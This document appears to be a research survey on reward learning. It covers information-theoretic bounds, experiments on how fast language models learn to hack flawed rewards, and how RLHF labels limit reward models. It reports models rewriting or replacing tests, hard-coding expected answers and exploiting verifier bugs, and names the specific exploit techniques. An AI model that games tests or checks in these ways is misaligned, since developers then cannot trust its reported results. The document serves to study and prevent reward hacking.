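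α is a lower limit on how quickly a person's chance of choosing the better episode rises with the difference in reward. The proof requires α to be above zero, so it depends on people making mistakes when two episodes are close in reward. If people always chose the better episode, a learner could learn the order of the outcomes but not how far apart their rewards were. However many comparisons it received, it couldn't tell whether a guaranteed middling outcome is better than an even gamble between a good one and a bad one.

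The learner must also know how differences in reward translate into choices. Wang, Liu and Jin show that the best policy can otherwise remain undetermined. Under the standard model, α shrinks exponentially as the range of rewards grows. If rewards can differ by 10 units, the factor 1/α² is nearly 500 million. This is because people almost always choose the higher-reward option when the difference is large, so their choices reveal little about the size of the difference.

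### What each bit costs

Learning is expensive if it requires many bits, or if the agent has to give up a lot of reward to obtain each one. The framework that Lu and colleagues developed combines the two. Its measure of failure is regret, the total reward an agent loses over T steps compared with the best possible policy. If the agent has to learn I bits and Γ is the average price of a bit, then

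regret ≤ √(I × Γ × T) + the regret that remains after learning them

The information ratio, Γ, is the square of the reward lost on a step divided by the bits gained on that step. Suppose an agent uses Thompson sampling to find the best of 1,024 actions, each with a reward between 0 and 1. On each step, it draws a guess about the environment from its current beliefs and acts on that guess. Identifying the best action takes at most 10 bits, and Γ is at most about 355. Over a million steps, the regret, or total reward lost, is therefore at most about 60,000, which is 6% of the largest possible reward. Doubling the number of actions adds only one bit to the information needed but doubles the upper limit on Γ.

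An agent can often learn a good enough policy from fewer bits than it would need to learn the best one. Lu and colleagues analyse an agent that looks for any action within a small margin of the best. If the actions' rewards vary independently, the number of bits it needs depends on how common such actions are, not on how many actions exist. An exploit can likewise take few bits to learn if it earns almost as much proxy reward as doing the task as intended and is easier to find.

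The framework gives an upper limit on regret, so it can't prove that too little information must slow learning. It does show that the number of bits is a poor guide to training time unless one also knows how much regret the learner incurs to gain each bit.

### When more labels cannot help

If information accumulates, a shortage of it per episode causes only delay. Cao (2025), in *The Alignment Bottleneck*, argues for a more pessimistic conclusion. In Cao's model, people compress what they value into a judgement and then express that judgement as feedback. If the feedback carries at most C bits about which of M targets a person has in mind, and every wrong guess counts as a complete failure, the learner's error rate is at least

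1 − (C + 1) / log₂ M

With 1,024 possible targets and one bit of feedback, the learner fails at least 80% of the time. The formula for this minimum failure rate does not include the size of the training set, so Cao concludes that adding labels alone cannot overcome the limit.

That conclusion assumes a new target for every sample, which does not fit a fixed goal. In Cao's model, the learner must act on a single piece of feedback about each target. Earlier samples can teach it how people express themselves but not what the current person wants. This reasonably describes an assistant that gets one vague request from each new user. If the target stays the same, information accumulates across episodes, and after nine episodes at one bit each the formula no longer implies any error.

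Even when the goal is fixed, more labels may not help if they all contain the same mistake. This can happen when reviewers cannot tell a program that works from one that only passes the tests.

Cao also suggests that once a model has learned everything useful from the feedback, further training teaches it the quirks of the people who gave the feedback, which could help explain flattery and reward hacking. This is plausible, but the theorem only limits how much useful information the feedback provides, and does not determine what a model learns once it has learned all of that information.

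### From these theorems to unintended goals

These bounds don't depend on whether the developers wanted the behaviour that earns the reward. If an honest solution and an exploit have the same coverage and earn the same reward, the theory gives no reason to expect the model to learn one sooner than the other.

Differences in coverage can make exploits easier to find than honest solutions. Suppose a task takes 20 steps and a model gets each step right 80% of the time. It solves the task honestly about once in 87 attempts. If an exploit takes three steps, each of which the model tries half the time, it succeeds once in eight attempts. At 95% accuracy per step, the model solves the task honestly in more than one attempt in three, so honest success becomes more common than the exploit. But on a task of 200 steps, the same accuracy yields one honest success in about 28,000 attempts. Longer tasks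 would therefore make exploits more common relative to honest successes, as long as the exploits stay short and the model sometimes tries them.

Errors in the reward can create another. The theorems guarantee that the learner will score well on the reward it receives, which in practice is the proxy. The bound by Zhu and colleagues on performance on unseen problems also applies to the reward received, so a model could satisfy it with an exploit that works on every problem. Wang, Liu and Jin allow for errors in the reward, but only if they are small on every possible episode. A test-based reward that gives full marks when the model has rewritten the test file breaks that condition, even if such episodes are extremely rare at first.

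The prior matters because the counting bound limits how reliably a model can reach the particular goal that the rewards specify. A model can miss that goal without any information from the rewards, by keeping its earlier inclinations. The bound limits how quickly rewards could instil one specific unintended goal, but it sets no minimum time for a model to end up with some unintended goal.

Most of these theorems concern the number of samples needed to find a nearly optimal policy. But a model could acquire an unintended goal long before its policy is nearly optimal, while it is still bad at pursuing that goal.

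Worst-case bounds also don't determine how fast a particular run learns. With the same lock and reward, the number of attempts needed was about a million or about eight, depending on the starting model. Predicting when a real model will adopt an exploit would require knowing how often it produces the exploit at the start and how much each update increases that frequency.

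## How quickly models learn to exploit flawed rewards in experiments

Prime Intellect's *Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints* (2026) describes a simple way to measure how a behaviour's starting frequency affects how fast reinforcement learning amplifies it. The researchers asked Llama 3.2-1B-Instruct, a model with about one billion parameters, to write stories about an ancient forest, and rewarded stories that contained a particular word. Only the rewards pointed the model towards that word. Each run lasted 100 steps of 128 attempts.

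| Rewarded word | Share of stories with the word before training | Chance that 128 attempts include it | Steps until half the stories had it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tuesday | 0.16% | 19% | More than 100 |
| Copper | 0.31% | 33% | 45 |
| Ocean | 0.47% | 45% | 44 |
| Midnight | 1.56% | 87% | 18 |
| Forgotten | 7.81% | Almost 100% | 11 |

At the start of training, only about one batch in five contained the word "Tuesday". In the rest, no story earned the hidden reward, so the update could not reinforce the word. "Tuesday" should still appear about once in 625 attempts, or five steps, so the wait for the first example explains little of the delay. After that, the model has to keep producing the word for its frequency to grow.

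For "midnight" and "forgotten", the odds that a story contained the word grew by about 25% per step on average. At that pace, "copper" would have reached 50% after about 26 steps and "Tuesday" after about 29, but "copper" took 45 steps and "Tuesday" was still at 47.7% after 100. Growth was slower for words that were missing from most batches, as expected if sampling slowed learning.

These results are too limited to establish a precise law. The starting frequencies match counts of 1, 2, 3, 10 and 50 in 640 stories. If the researchers measured them this way, the figure for "Tuesday" comes from a single story, and the true rate could plausibly have been anywhere from 0.004% to 0.9%. The words also differ in how well they suit the task. "Copper" fits easily into a forest story, but rewarding "Tuesday" led the model to write a different kind of story, in which "iron" became 20 percentage points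 more common.

Prime Intellect concludes that no behaviour is too rare for training to amplify, but the runs support this only for behaviours that start at around one in 600 attempts. A behaviour that starts at one in a million would have about a 1% chance of appearing even once in 12,800 attempts.

### Competition from the intended task

In another set of runs, the researchers rewarded the word "silver" in short texts that also had to follow up to nine explicit rules, such as avoiding commas and using exactly five sentences. The total reward was a weighted average of the scores for following the rules and for using the hidden word. The researchers changed how the rules counted towards the score but kept the prompts and the hidden reward the same.

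| How the rules counted | Score for following the rules | Steps until half the texts had "silver" |
|---|---|---|
| All of them had to be met | Stuck near 0 | 38 |
| Only the easiest one counted | 1.0 from the start | 47 |
| Meeting any one was enough | 1.0 from the start | 51 |
| Average over all of them | Rose from 0.67 to 0.95 | 58 |
| Average over seven of them | Rose from 0.72 to 0.9 | 77 |

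The exploit spread fastest when the model could make no progress on the rules, and slowest when it could improve gradually. Prime Intellect's explanation is that each attempt provides about one bit of information, which the different rewards share. Under this explanation, a task the model is still learning uses most of the information, and the rest can reinforce an exploit.

The runs suggest that the rewards compete, but they don't show that the rewards compete for bits. An average over nine rules can take ten values, and the hidden word doubles the possible combinations to twenty, so a single reward could carry up to 4.3 bits. The one-bit figure covers only whether an attempt did better or worse than average, while algorithms like GRPO also use the size of the difference.

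Competition can instead come from the way GRPO normalises rewards, because it divides each attempt's difference from the group's average reward by the group's standard deviation. Suppose the hidden word makes up 20% of the reward and appears in one of 16 attempts. If all 16 do equally well on the rules, the standard deviation of the total reward is about 0.05, and the attempt with the word gets an advantage of 3.9. If the rule scores vary with a standard deviation of 0.2, the standard deviation of the total reward rises to about 0.17, and the word's average advantage falls to 1.1, even though the reward for the word is as large and as clear as before.

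*Decomposer* (2026), a paper about converting music into computer programs, describes the same problem, in which the part of the reward that varies most can dominate the advantage. *GDPO* (2026) normalises each part separately before adding them. Running the "silver" experiment with both methods would help show whether normalisation causes the competition, since the rewards would be identical.

Some of the gaps in the table may be due to chance. In a separate test of system prompts, the run without a system prompt took 64 steps. A system prompt that told the model not to write about metals reduced this to 41, perhaps because mentioning metals made "silver" more likely. A three-billion-parameter model took 66 steps without the prompt and 53 with it.

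The result for easy rules also depends on the hidden word earning a bonus. A text that followed every rule could still earn more by including "silver". Pass/fail tests have no such bonus, so very easy tasks should protect against cheating on them, even though they encouraged this exploit.

### Tests that a model can rewrite

In *From Rebound to Remedy*, Wu and Tang (2026) trained Phi-4-mini-instruct and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on medium and hard problems from LeetCode, a collection of programming exercises. Code earned a reward of 0.5 if it compiled and 3 more if it passed every test. The models could also replace the function that ran the tests, although Wu and Tang never suggested this in the prompt.

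Many attempts replaced the tests from the first step, but most of these failed because the models wrote new tests that their own code couldn't pass. After about 10 steps, the models mostly tried to solve the problems honestly, with little success. From about step 25 they went back to replacing the tests, now with print statements that could not fail. This pattern appeared in five runs of each model. By the end of training, Phi hacked 99.9% of new problems when it had access to the tests. Without access it solved only 1.2%, compared with 15.2% for a version trained without the loophole.

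To test whether a lack of honest successes caused the switch, Wu and Tang limited how many correct solutions could contribute to each update. They tried limits from 50 down to 10 of the 256 attempts in a step, and both models began hacking earlier under lower limits. The limit did not increase the information in the reward for an exploit, so this is good evidence that competition from honest solutions affects when hacking begins. Results on easier problems were consistent with this. Phi kept solving them honestly and never switched, while Llama solved fewer of them and still turned to hacking.

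Wu and Tang also suggest that practising honest solutions taught the models what passing code looks like, which made their later hacks more effective. That may have helped, but the runs with the lowest limits had the shortest honest phase and hacked soonest, so long practice was not necessary.

Harder tasks may also make a model more inclined to cheat before reinforcement learning begins. Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, planted shortcuts in text versions of games such as Wordle and tested five models without training them further. Most used the shortcuts more often as the games became harder. Harder tasks could therefore speed up hacking in reinforcement learning both by making rewards for honest solutions rarer and by making the model use the exploit more often from the start.

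That base rate can also differ greatly between exploits. In a broader comparison, Roth and colleagues found that GPT-5.4 never opened a hidden file containing the answer, but exploited planted software bugs in 28% of trials. A low rate for one exploit is therefore weak evidence that a model will avoid others.

### Why the starting rate does not settle the timing

An earlier experiment used a similar test-replacing loophole with Qwen3-4B, which hacked or tried to hack in 0.09% of attempts before training. With 256 attempts per step, about one step in five would have contained a hack or an attempted hack at first. The model still began to hack regularly after about 80–100 steps.

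*SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) has much more data on this kind of loophole, from 325 training runs of Qwen3-0.6B and Qwen3-4B with more than 19.3 million attempts. It defines onset as the first step at which at least half of the attempts are hacks. In the runs where models could replace the tests, the hack count includes some failed hacks, as well as correct solutions that came with weakened tests, so the measured onset can be earlier than it would be if only successful cheats were counted.

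A higher hacking rate before training did not reliably lead to an earlier onset. This is compatible with Prime Intellect's results, because a behaviour's starting rate can matter when everything else is equal but be a poor predictor when the training recipe changes.

Training with 32 or 64 attempts per problem instead of 16 could make exploitation start at an earlier step. If an exploit has a base rate of 0.1%, a step of 256 attempts has a 23% chance of including it, while a step of 1,024 has a 64% chance. A single success also gets a larger advantage in a larger group. But an earlier start does not necessarily mean that the model needed fewer attempts, since each step with 64 attempts per problem used four times as many as a step with 16.

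Hacking also tended to start earlier when easy problems came first. Deng and colleagues suggest that this order leaves the hard problems for later, when the model has already found an exploit and few honest solutions remain to compete with it. They delayed the onset of hacking by an average of 96.6% compared with four simpler orderings by choosing the order of problems more carefully. The reward stayed the same, so the time before hacking starts can nearly double without any change in reward bandwidth.

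They chose these orderings with a simulator that tracks how often a model solves each problem, hacks it or does neither. It also estimates how a reward on one problem changes the model's behaviour on others. They fitted the simulator to ten runs of the smaller model, then used it to predict the median onset of hacking for eight recipes with the larger one. The average error was 11.3%, whereas the median of five real runs differed from the median of five others with the same recipe by 24%. Studies that report a single training run therefore give only a rough guide to when hacking will begin.

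At one lower learning rate, the simulator's error was exactly zero. Deng and colleagues recorded the last step as the onset when hacking never reached 50%, which is probably what happened in those runs. If so, the size of each update can affect whether hacking reaches 50% within a given training budget.

### How a rare exploit can overtake honest solutions

Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, derive a condition for hacks to make up a growing share of the attempts that pass. They analyse an idealised form of training that follows the exact gradient in very small steps. Let p be the pass rate and q the share of passing attempts that are hacks. The logarithm of the odds that a passing attempt is a hack then changes at the rate

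p(1 − p) × [(s_H − s_G)·(s_G − s_N) + q‖s_H − s_G‖²]

Here s_H, s_G and s_N are the directions in which changing the model's parameters would most increase the probability of hacks, correct answers and failures, respectively. The product (s_H − s_G)·(s_G − s_N) is positive if learning to prefer correct answers to failures also shifts the model from correct answers towards hacks. A negative product slows the growth of hacking. The term containing q is never negative, and it grows as a larger share of the rewards goes to hacks.

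In a simple model with one adjustable number for each of the three outcomes on a problem, where learning on one problem never affects another, the expression in brackets reduces to 2q − 1. Hacks then become more common relative to correct answers only if they already make up more than half of the passing attempts. A rare hack could therefore do so only on problems where correct answers are even rarer.

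In the experiments, however, exploits that began as a tiny share of attempts came to dominate training, probably because real models carry what they learn from one problem to another. Replacing the test function works on every LeetCode problem, whereas each problem needs its own honest solution. A model can therefore learn the exploit on problems it can't solve and then use it on ones it could have solved honestly.

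Deng and colleagues found signs of this with a second loophole, which rewarded code for passing the few examples shown in the problem. At first, most code that passed only the examples was simply wrong, and code that hard-coded the expected answers was much rarer, but hard-coding eventually dominated. Using their simulator, they also found that a few problems where the model had hard-coded answers or taken similar shortcuts had an especially strong influence on other problems.

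Moya and colleagues also prove that if the flawed test is the only feedback, a complete record of training contains no evidence about which passing answers are hacks. The record would be the same no matter which of those answers were correct, so collecting more rewards of the same kind doesn't help identify the hacks.

### A few bad examples before reinforcement learning

Only two off-the-shelf models, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, learned to hack Khalifa and colleagues' arithmetic puzzles. Most of the larger models among the other six also learned to hack after fine-tuning on contaminated examples.

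The contamination was accidental. The examples came from OpenAI's o4-mini, which occasionally rewrote the test when it couldn't solve a puzzle. The researchers kept every example that passed the test, a common way to filter such data, so about 190 of the 15,599 examples were successful cheats.

After this fine-tuning, the models still almost never hacked. During reinforcement learning, hacking rose to a peak of 80–90% in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B. The exploit appeared within about 100 steps, or roughly 25,600 attempts. Llama-3.1-8B was trained on the same examples but never learned the exploit. Hacking stayed below 20% in two smaller models, Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-4B.

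The researchers fine-tuned three models of about three billion parameters on sets of 2,000 examples, of which 5%, 10% or 20% were hacks, and then trained them with reinforcement learning. In all three models, hacking took longest to develop with the 5% set. Llama-3.2-3B eventually reached a hacking rate of about 80% with every set, so for that model the share of hacks affected only the speed. Qwen2.5-3B levelled off at about 19% with the 5% set, well below its level with the other two.

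The reward and the amount of training were the same throughout, so this experiment is strong evidence that a model's starting inclinations affect how quickly it learns an exploit. For Llama-3.2-3B, the concentration of hacks in the examples mattered more than their number. The model hacked far more after seeing 100 hacks among 2,000 examples than after seeing 190 among 15,599.

The examples also appear to have influenced which exploit the models learned. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which had seen the contaminated examples, cheated almost entirely by rewriting the test. Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct discovered hacking through reinforcement learning alone and always changed the target number to one it could reach. Both exploits earned the same reward, so the reward did not determine which one each model used.

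### Models that hardly learned to hack

The research group EleutherAI had much more trouble producing reward hacking. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* describes about 750 programming problems with 26 kinds of exploit, including hidden comments that skip the tests and ways of reading the expected answers. The problem descriptions contained hints that a model could use to work out the exploit.

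The researchers tried many forms of reinforcement learning on Qwen3 models, mainly those with 8 and 14 billion parameters. They varied the mix of exploits and the training settings, and in some runs gave the models feedback on a first attempt before a second one. The models learned to hack very slowly or not at all unless the prompt told them to look for exploits. In one run, the gap between the flawed test's score and a secure test's score grew about five times more slowly than the reward. Even that slow growth overstated how much the models hacked deliberately, because many answers that passed only the flawed test were honest solutions with bugs.

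This result deserves as much weight as the successful demonstrations. Researchers who fail to produce hacking have less reason to publish, so the published onset times may come disproportionately from environments where hacking is easy to learn.

The number of exploits might explain the difference. The 26 kinds are spread over 750 problems, so each works on fewer than 30 problems on average. A model that learns one and doesn't generalise from it has to discover the next separately, while a model on LeetCode can reuse one exploit, replacing the tests, on every problem. The model family alone does not explain the difference, since Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-0.6B readily learned the LeetCode exploit.

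A related explanation from EleutherAI is that Qwen3 models don't easily generalise an inclination to hack. Its researchers fine-tuned models on 371 examples covering 13 kinds of exploit, then tested them on 13 other kinds. When asked for exploits, Qwen3-32B and GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, both found about 35% of them. Without being asked, GPT-OSS still used exploits in about 25% of cases, while Qwen3 did so in fewer than 5%.

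### Early exploits often look accidental

Ordinary sampling is a slow way to measure an exploit that appears once in a million attempts, so EleutherAI tried a faster method called importance sampling. The researchers gave GPT-OSS-20B the opening of a chain of reasoning that pointed towards an exploit, then let it finish the answer. They corrected the measured exploit rate for how unlikely the model was to write that opening itself.

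Suppose an opening leads to an exploit half the time, and the model is 1,000 times less likely to write that opening than the source that supplied it. Each exploit then counts as one thousandth of an exploit, so the estimated natural rate is 0.05%. The method works well only if the openings resemble the way the model would arrive at an exploit on its own.

At the first three checkpoints, the method's estimates of the exploit rate were between 60 and about 100,000 times too low. At the earliest, it estimated 3 in a billion, while direct sampling found about 3 in 10,000. The estimates became roughly accurate only once exploits were common enough to measure directly. Their trend did predict which exploits would become common, but this was an easy test because it mostly required distinguishing models trained on exploits from models trained on other data.

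The estimates were low mainly because most early exploits involved no reasoning about exploits. The researchers searched successful exploits for words such as "cheat" and "bypass". These words were missing from 62.5% of the 56 exploits examined at the third checkpoint, but from only 16.7% of the 192 examined at a later checkpoint, when hacking was more common. Early exploits seemed to satisfy flawed tests by accident, and only later ones looked deliberate.

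This experiment used supervised fine-tuning on exploits, so it does not show how the same change would happen under reinforcement learning. Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026), in *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, found a similar change when training with rewards. They trained Qwen2.5-Coder-14B on programming problems with flawed tests, which a model could pass by returning an object that compares as equal to anything, ending the program early or editing a configuration file.

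The researchers showed the model the same set of hacks at several points in training. At step 40, its reasoning treated them as correct solutions in 82% of cases. By step 200, this had fallen to 14%, and in 74% of cases its reasoning described them as wrong. AI judges classified the reasoning, and their labels usually matched those of human reviewers.

When questioned directly, the model showed three abilities that passed the researchers' threshold before hacking became frequent: assessing whether code was correct (at about step 27), predicting what the flawed tests would accept (about step 47), and explaining how to exploit them (about step 103). Sustained hacking, which the researchers defined as hacking in at least 25% of attempts at two consecutive checks, began at about step 164.

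The rewards could reinforce an accidental exploit as strongly as a deliberate one, because the tests did not check the model's reasoning. Estimates based only on how often a model deliberately plans to cheat can therefore greatly overestimate how long it will take for reinforcement learning to have an exploit to amplify.

### Bits, sampling or competition?

The onset times vary widely, partly because the studies use different thresholds. In the table, the number of attempts is the number of steps multiplied by the attempts per step.

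| Study and model | Task and loophole | Definition of onset | Onset | Attempts by then |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prime Intellect, Llama 3.2-1B | Forest stories, hidden keyword | 50% of attempts | Step 11 to beyond 100, for words starting below 10% | 1,400 to over 12,800 |
| Wu and Tang, Phi-4-mini and Llama-3.2-3B | LeetCode, replace the tests | Start of the successful hacking phase | About step 25 | About 6,400 |
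| Earlier test-replacing experiment, Qwen3-4B | LeetCode, replace the tests | Regular hacking, no fixed threshold | Steps 80–100 | 20,000–26,000 |
| Deng and colleagues, Qwen3-0.6B and 4B | LeetCode, replace the tests or hard-code examples | 50% of attempts | Depends on recipe and run | Varies |
| Khalifa and colleagues, eight models of 3–8 billion parameters | Arithmetic puzzles, edit the test or the puzzle | Visible rise, no fixed threshold | Two of eight without bad examples; within about 100 steps for those that hacked after them | Up to about 25,600 |
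| Beigi and colleagues, Qwen2.5-Coder-14B | Programming problems, three exploits | 25% at two checks in a row | About step 164 | – |
| EleutherAI, Qwen3-8B and 14B | Programming problems, 26 exploits | No fixed threshold | High rates never reached | – |

In the fastest cases, models learned to exploit the reward from very little feedback. Wu and Tang's reward had three possible values, so each reward could carry at most 1.6 bits. The 6,400 rewards given before successful hacking began could carry at most about 10,000 bits, or 1.3 kilobytes, and much of that concerned whether the code compiled. This fits the view that rewards only need to select a behaviour the model can already produce.

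None of these experiments varied only the amount of information in the reward, so they can't show whether richer rewards would have made hacking appear sooner. Beigi and colleagues used a richer reward, the share of tests passed, and hacking began later than in most of the other studies. But their model, problems and exploits were also different, so the later onset is weak evidence about the effect of richer rewards.

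The timing of the fastest growth doesn't distinguish between the two explanations either. In Prime Intellect's runs, the hidden reward varied most between attempts just as the exploit took off, when "silver" appeared in 34–58% of texts. But a yes-or-no reward also carries the most information when about half of attempts earn it.

More informative evidence comes from cases where the reward stayed the same but hacking emerged at a different speed. In the clearest case, Beigi and colleagues took a model that was hacking in 40% of attempts and trained it for 80 steps with accurate tests, which reduced hacking to 3%. When they restored the flawed tests, hacking reached 25% again in 22 steps, compared with 164 the first time. The flawed reward was the same both times, so the difference came from what the model had already learned. Part of the speed-up came from the second period starting with a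 higher rate of hacking, 3%.

How often a model tries a rare behaviour best explains why rare words spread slowly and why more attempts per problem can speed up hacking. It also fits the effect of contaminated examples, which had already made an exploit more likely when the rewards began. Competition from honest solutions better explains why Wu and Tang's limit on correct solutions made hacking start earlier, and it fits Deng and colleagues' results on the order of problems. EleutherAI's results suggest that it also matters how widely a model applies an exploit once it has found one.

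These factors can work together, and scarce information could also slow the process. The experiments show only that exploitation can start after about 20 steps instead of more than 160, or within 100 steps instead of never, without any change in the amount of information in the rewards.

### Planted loopholes and natural ones

Researchers planted all of these loopholes, and most are easier to exploit than one would expect in a carefully built training environment. Wu and Tang gave their models permission to change the tests, which they describe as a stress test, not a typical configuration. Prime Intellect directly rewarded an arbitrary word. Even EleutherAI, whose models rarely hacked, put hints in the problem descriptions.

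A natural loophole may require several unusual actions in a row, or work on only a few tasks. Either would delay hacking, because the model would find the exploit less often and have fewer chances to reuse it. Natural loopholes are also harder to measure. Prime Intellect could count a keyword exactly, but an exploit that nobody anticipated may be widespread before anyone knows what to look for.

However, real training environments do contain loopholes. Deng and colleagues, citing an August 2026 report from Anthropic, describe hacks and loopholes that began to outpace efforts to filter or fix them. The about 190 cheats in Khalifa and colleagues' examples also arose without anyone asking for them.

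Large training runs also give a model many more chances to find a rare exploit. DeepSeek-R1-Zero trained on 5.3 million episodes, about 200 times as many as Qwen3-4B needed before it regularly replaced its tests. In a run of that size, an exploit with a base rate of one in a million would appear about five times, even if training did nothing to encourage it. Whether five rewards could start making the exploit common would depend on how much each one changed the model and how many other tasks the exploit worked on.

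## How many human labels go into training, and what happens when they run out

People can't check millions of answers as a program can, so RLHF uses a reward model, trained on a limited number of human judgements, to score them. Those judgements limit how much the training process can learn about what people want, but there is no similar limit on how many answers the reward model can score. This is the main reason to suspect that a shortage of human feedback hinders the learning of intended goals more than unintended ones.

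### From 900 comparisons to 1.4 million

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) taught a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips without writing a formula for a good backflip. One of the researchers watched pairs of video clips, each a second or two long, and picked the better one. This took 900 comparisons and less than an hour.

They also tested the method on standard robotics tasks that already had a reward formula. With 700 comparisons, agents did nearly as well as those trained on the formula itself. With 1,400 simulated comparisons they did slightly better, perhaps because the learned reward gave credit for behaviour that usually led to success. In these tasks, 1,400 answers of about one bit each trained agents at least as well as a numerical reward at every step.

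Language models needed more labels. For *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues collected 64,832 comparisons between summaries of Reddit posts, which took thousands of hours of labelling. For the InstructGPT paper, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), Ouyang, Wu and colleagues had contractors rank four to nine responses to each of about 33,000 prompts. Meta's *Llama 2* (2023) reports 1,418,091 new comparisons, which the company combined with public datasets for a total of 2.9 million.

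| Training project | Human judgements | Most they could carry |
|---|---|---|
| Backflip, 2017 | 900 comparisons | 113 bytes |
| Atari games, 2017 | 5,500 comparisons per game | 690 bytes |
| Reddit summaries, 2020 | 64,832 comparisons | 8 kilobytes |
| InstructGPT, 2022 | 33,000 rankings | 19–76 kilobytes |
| Llama 2, 2023 | 1,418,091 comparisons | 177 kilobytes |

These figures are history, and they are not a guide to the size of current datasets. The table counts one bit per comparison.

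### What a ranking can carry

There are K! ways to put K responses in order, so a ranking carries at most log₂(K!) bits, which is 4.6 bits for four responses and 18.5 bits for nine. A ranking of nine also gives 36 pairwise comparisons, but these carry fewer than 36 bits because many of them follow from others. If A beats B and B beats C, then A beats C. Because of this overlap, the reward model overfitted after a single pass when Ouyang and colleagues shuffled all the pairs together as if they were separate data, so they kept the pairs from each ranking together.

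Disagreement between labellers lowers the figures further. InstructGPT's labellers agreed with each other 72.6% of the time. Suppose each pair has one answer that people generally prefer, and each labeller independently picks it with probability q. Two labellers then agree with probability q² + (1−q)², which equals 0.726 when q is about 0.84. A label then carries only about 0.36 bits about the shared preference. If labellers instead all agree on the clear pairs and guess on the rest, a label carries 0.45 bits on average.

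Stiennon and colleagues found a similar rate of agreement, 72%, so by the first calculation their 64,832 comparisons carried about 22,000 bits, or less than three kilobytes. Asking three people about the same pair and taking the majority answer raised agreement with the researchers from 72% to 77%. They usually asked only one person per pair, because they preferred more pairs to cleaner answers. Removing the labels people were least confident about made the reward model worse, so even doubtful labels carried some information.

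Developers can also ask labellers how strongly they prefer the response they choose. Meta used a four-point scale, which gives eight possible answers and a ceiling of 3 bits per comparison. The ratings were informative, since Meta's safety reward model predicted the labeller's choice 94% of the time when one response was "significantly better", but only 55% of the time when the difference was negligible. According to the survey *Decoding Alignment* (2025), Anthropic discarded this kind of information in its 2022 work on a helpful and harmless assistant by dropping the comparisons with the weakest preferences and weighting the rest equally.

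### More scores than labels

Human preferences influence the labels, the labels influence the reward model, and the reward model's scores influence the policy. The data-processing inequality, a standard result in information theory, implies that no later step in such a chain can add information about those preferences. Once labelling stops, further training can't reveal more about human preferences than the labels do, although it may still make better use of the labels.

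Training goes on for much longer than labelling. Stiennon and colleagues ran a million episodes of reinforcement learning, about 15 for every human comparison. The 31,000 prompts used for reinforcement learning on InstructGPT had no human labels. Christiano and colleagues trained an agent to drive alongside other cars using about 1,300 comparisons and 4 million frames of play.

Every score carries information about the reward model, including its mistakes. The summarisation reward model, for example, was biased towards longer summaries. When an edit improved a summary by shortening it, people preferred the edited version 76% of the time, but the reward model scored it higher only 63% of the time. A million scores give a policy ample opportunity to pick up a bias like this, even if the labels contained very little information about length.

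Stiennon and colleagues tested what happens when policies are heavily optimised against such a reward model. They trained several policies against an early version of it, with weaker and stronger penalties for drifting from the starting model, and asked people to compare the results with summaries written by Reddit users. A little optimisation improved the summaries. With further optimisation, people liked them less even though the reward model predicted that they would like them more, and eventually its scores were negatively correlated with human preferences.

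### The gold-standard experiment

Measuring this effect precisely would take a huge number of human labels, so in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human labellers. They used this "gold" model to score 100,000 pairs of responses and labelled the higher-scoring response in each pair as preferred. They trained smaller proxy reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of those labels. They then optimised a language model against each proxy and tracked the gold score.

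They used two methods of optimisation. One was ordinary reinforcement learning. The other, best-of-n sampling, draws n responses and keeps the one with the highest proxy score, without changing the model. To measure how far each had moved from the starting model, they used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which grows as the probabilities of responses shift. For best-of-n it is log n − (n−1)/n. Writing d for its square root, they found that the gold score R followed

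R = d(α − βd) for best-of-n

R = d(α − β log d) for reinforcement learning

The coefficient α reflects how quickly the gold score improves at first, and β reflects how strongly the proxy's errors reduce it. If α is 1 and β is 0.25, the gold score under best-of-n peaks at d = 2, which means picking the best of about 150 responses. It would fall back to its starting level at d = 4, or the best of about 24 million. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it correctly predicted results up to n = 60,000.

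One of their test questions was "What is full of holes but still holds water?" The best of 10 responses by proxy score was "A sponge", with a proxy score of 0.23 and a gold score of 0.48. The best of 100 was about a tornado, with a proxy score of 0.90 and a gold score of −0.34. The best of 30,000 was about a pothole, and the gold model scored it 0.55, higher than the sponge, which is a reminder that the gold model is only a stand-in for human judgement.

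More comparisons led to higher gold scores and less over-optimisation. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size did little better than chance. Gao and colleagues also checked whether these proxies needed more labels or just more training on the same labels. The table shows the proxies' loss on comparisons that were not in their training data. Guessing gives a loss of 0.693, and the last column converts the improvement over guessing into bits.

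| Training data | Loss on new comparisons | Bits predicted per comparison |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 comparisons, one pass | 0.686 | 0.010 |
| The same 2,000, four passes | 0.684 | 0.013 |
| 8,000 different comparisons, one pass | 0.655 | 0.055 |

Using four times as many labels improved the gold score substantially, while going over the same labels four times didn't improve it at all. This is good evidence that, at least for small datasets, the amount of human information was what limited how well the proxy captured the intended reward.

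### Why the true reward falls

A shortage of labels explains why the true reward stops rising, but it doesn't by itself explain why it then falls. Suppose the proxy score is the true reward plus independent random noise, both normally distributed with equal variance. As the proxy score increases, the true reward then rises by half as much on average, and never falls. Gao and colleagues therefore attribute the fall mainly to the proxy failing on responses unlike any in its training data. If longer answers were always better in the labelled examples, the proxy may keep rewarding length well past the point where it helps.

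Errors like these can matter even when they are very rare. *How Neural Reward Models Learn Features for Policy Optimization* (Higuchi, Kawata and colleagues, 2026) points out that a small average error on ordinary responses doesn't guarantee a good policy, because optimisation favours the highest-scoring responses. In the standard theory, the best policy multiplies each response's starting probability by e^(score/β), where β here is the strength of the penalty for drifting. If a reward model correctly gives every response the same score, except that it overrates one in 10,000 by 10 points, its average error is 0.001 points. With β = 1, the overrated responses go from 0.01% of the policy's output to 69%.

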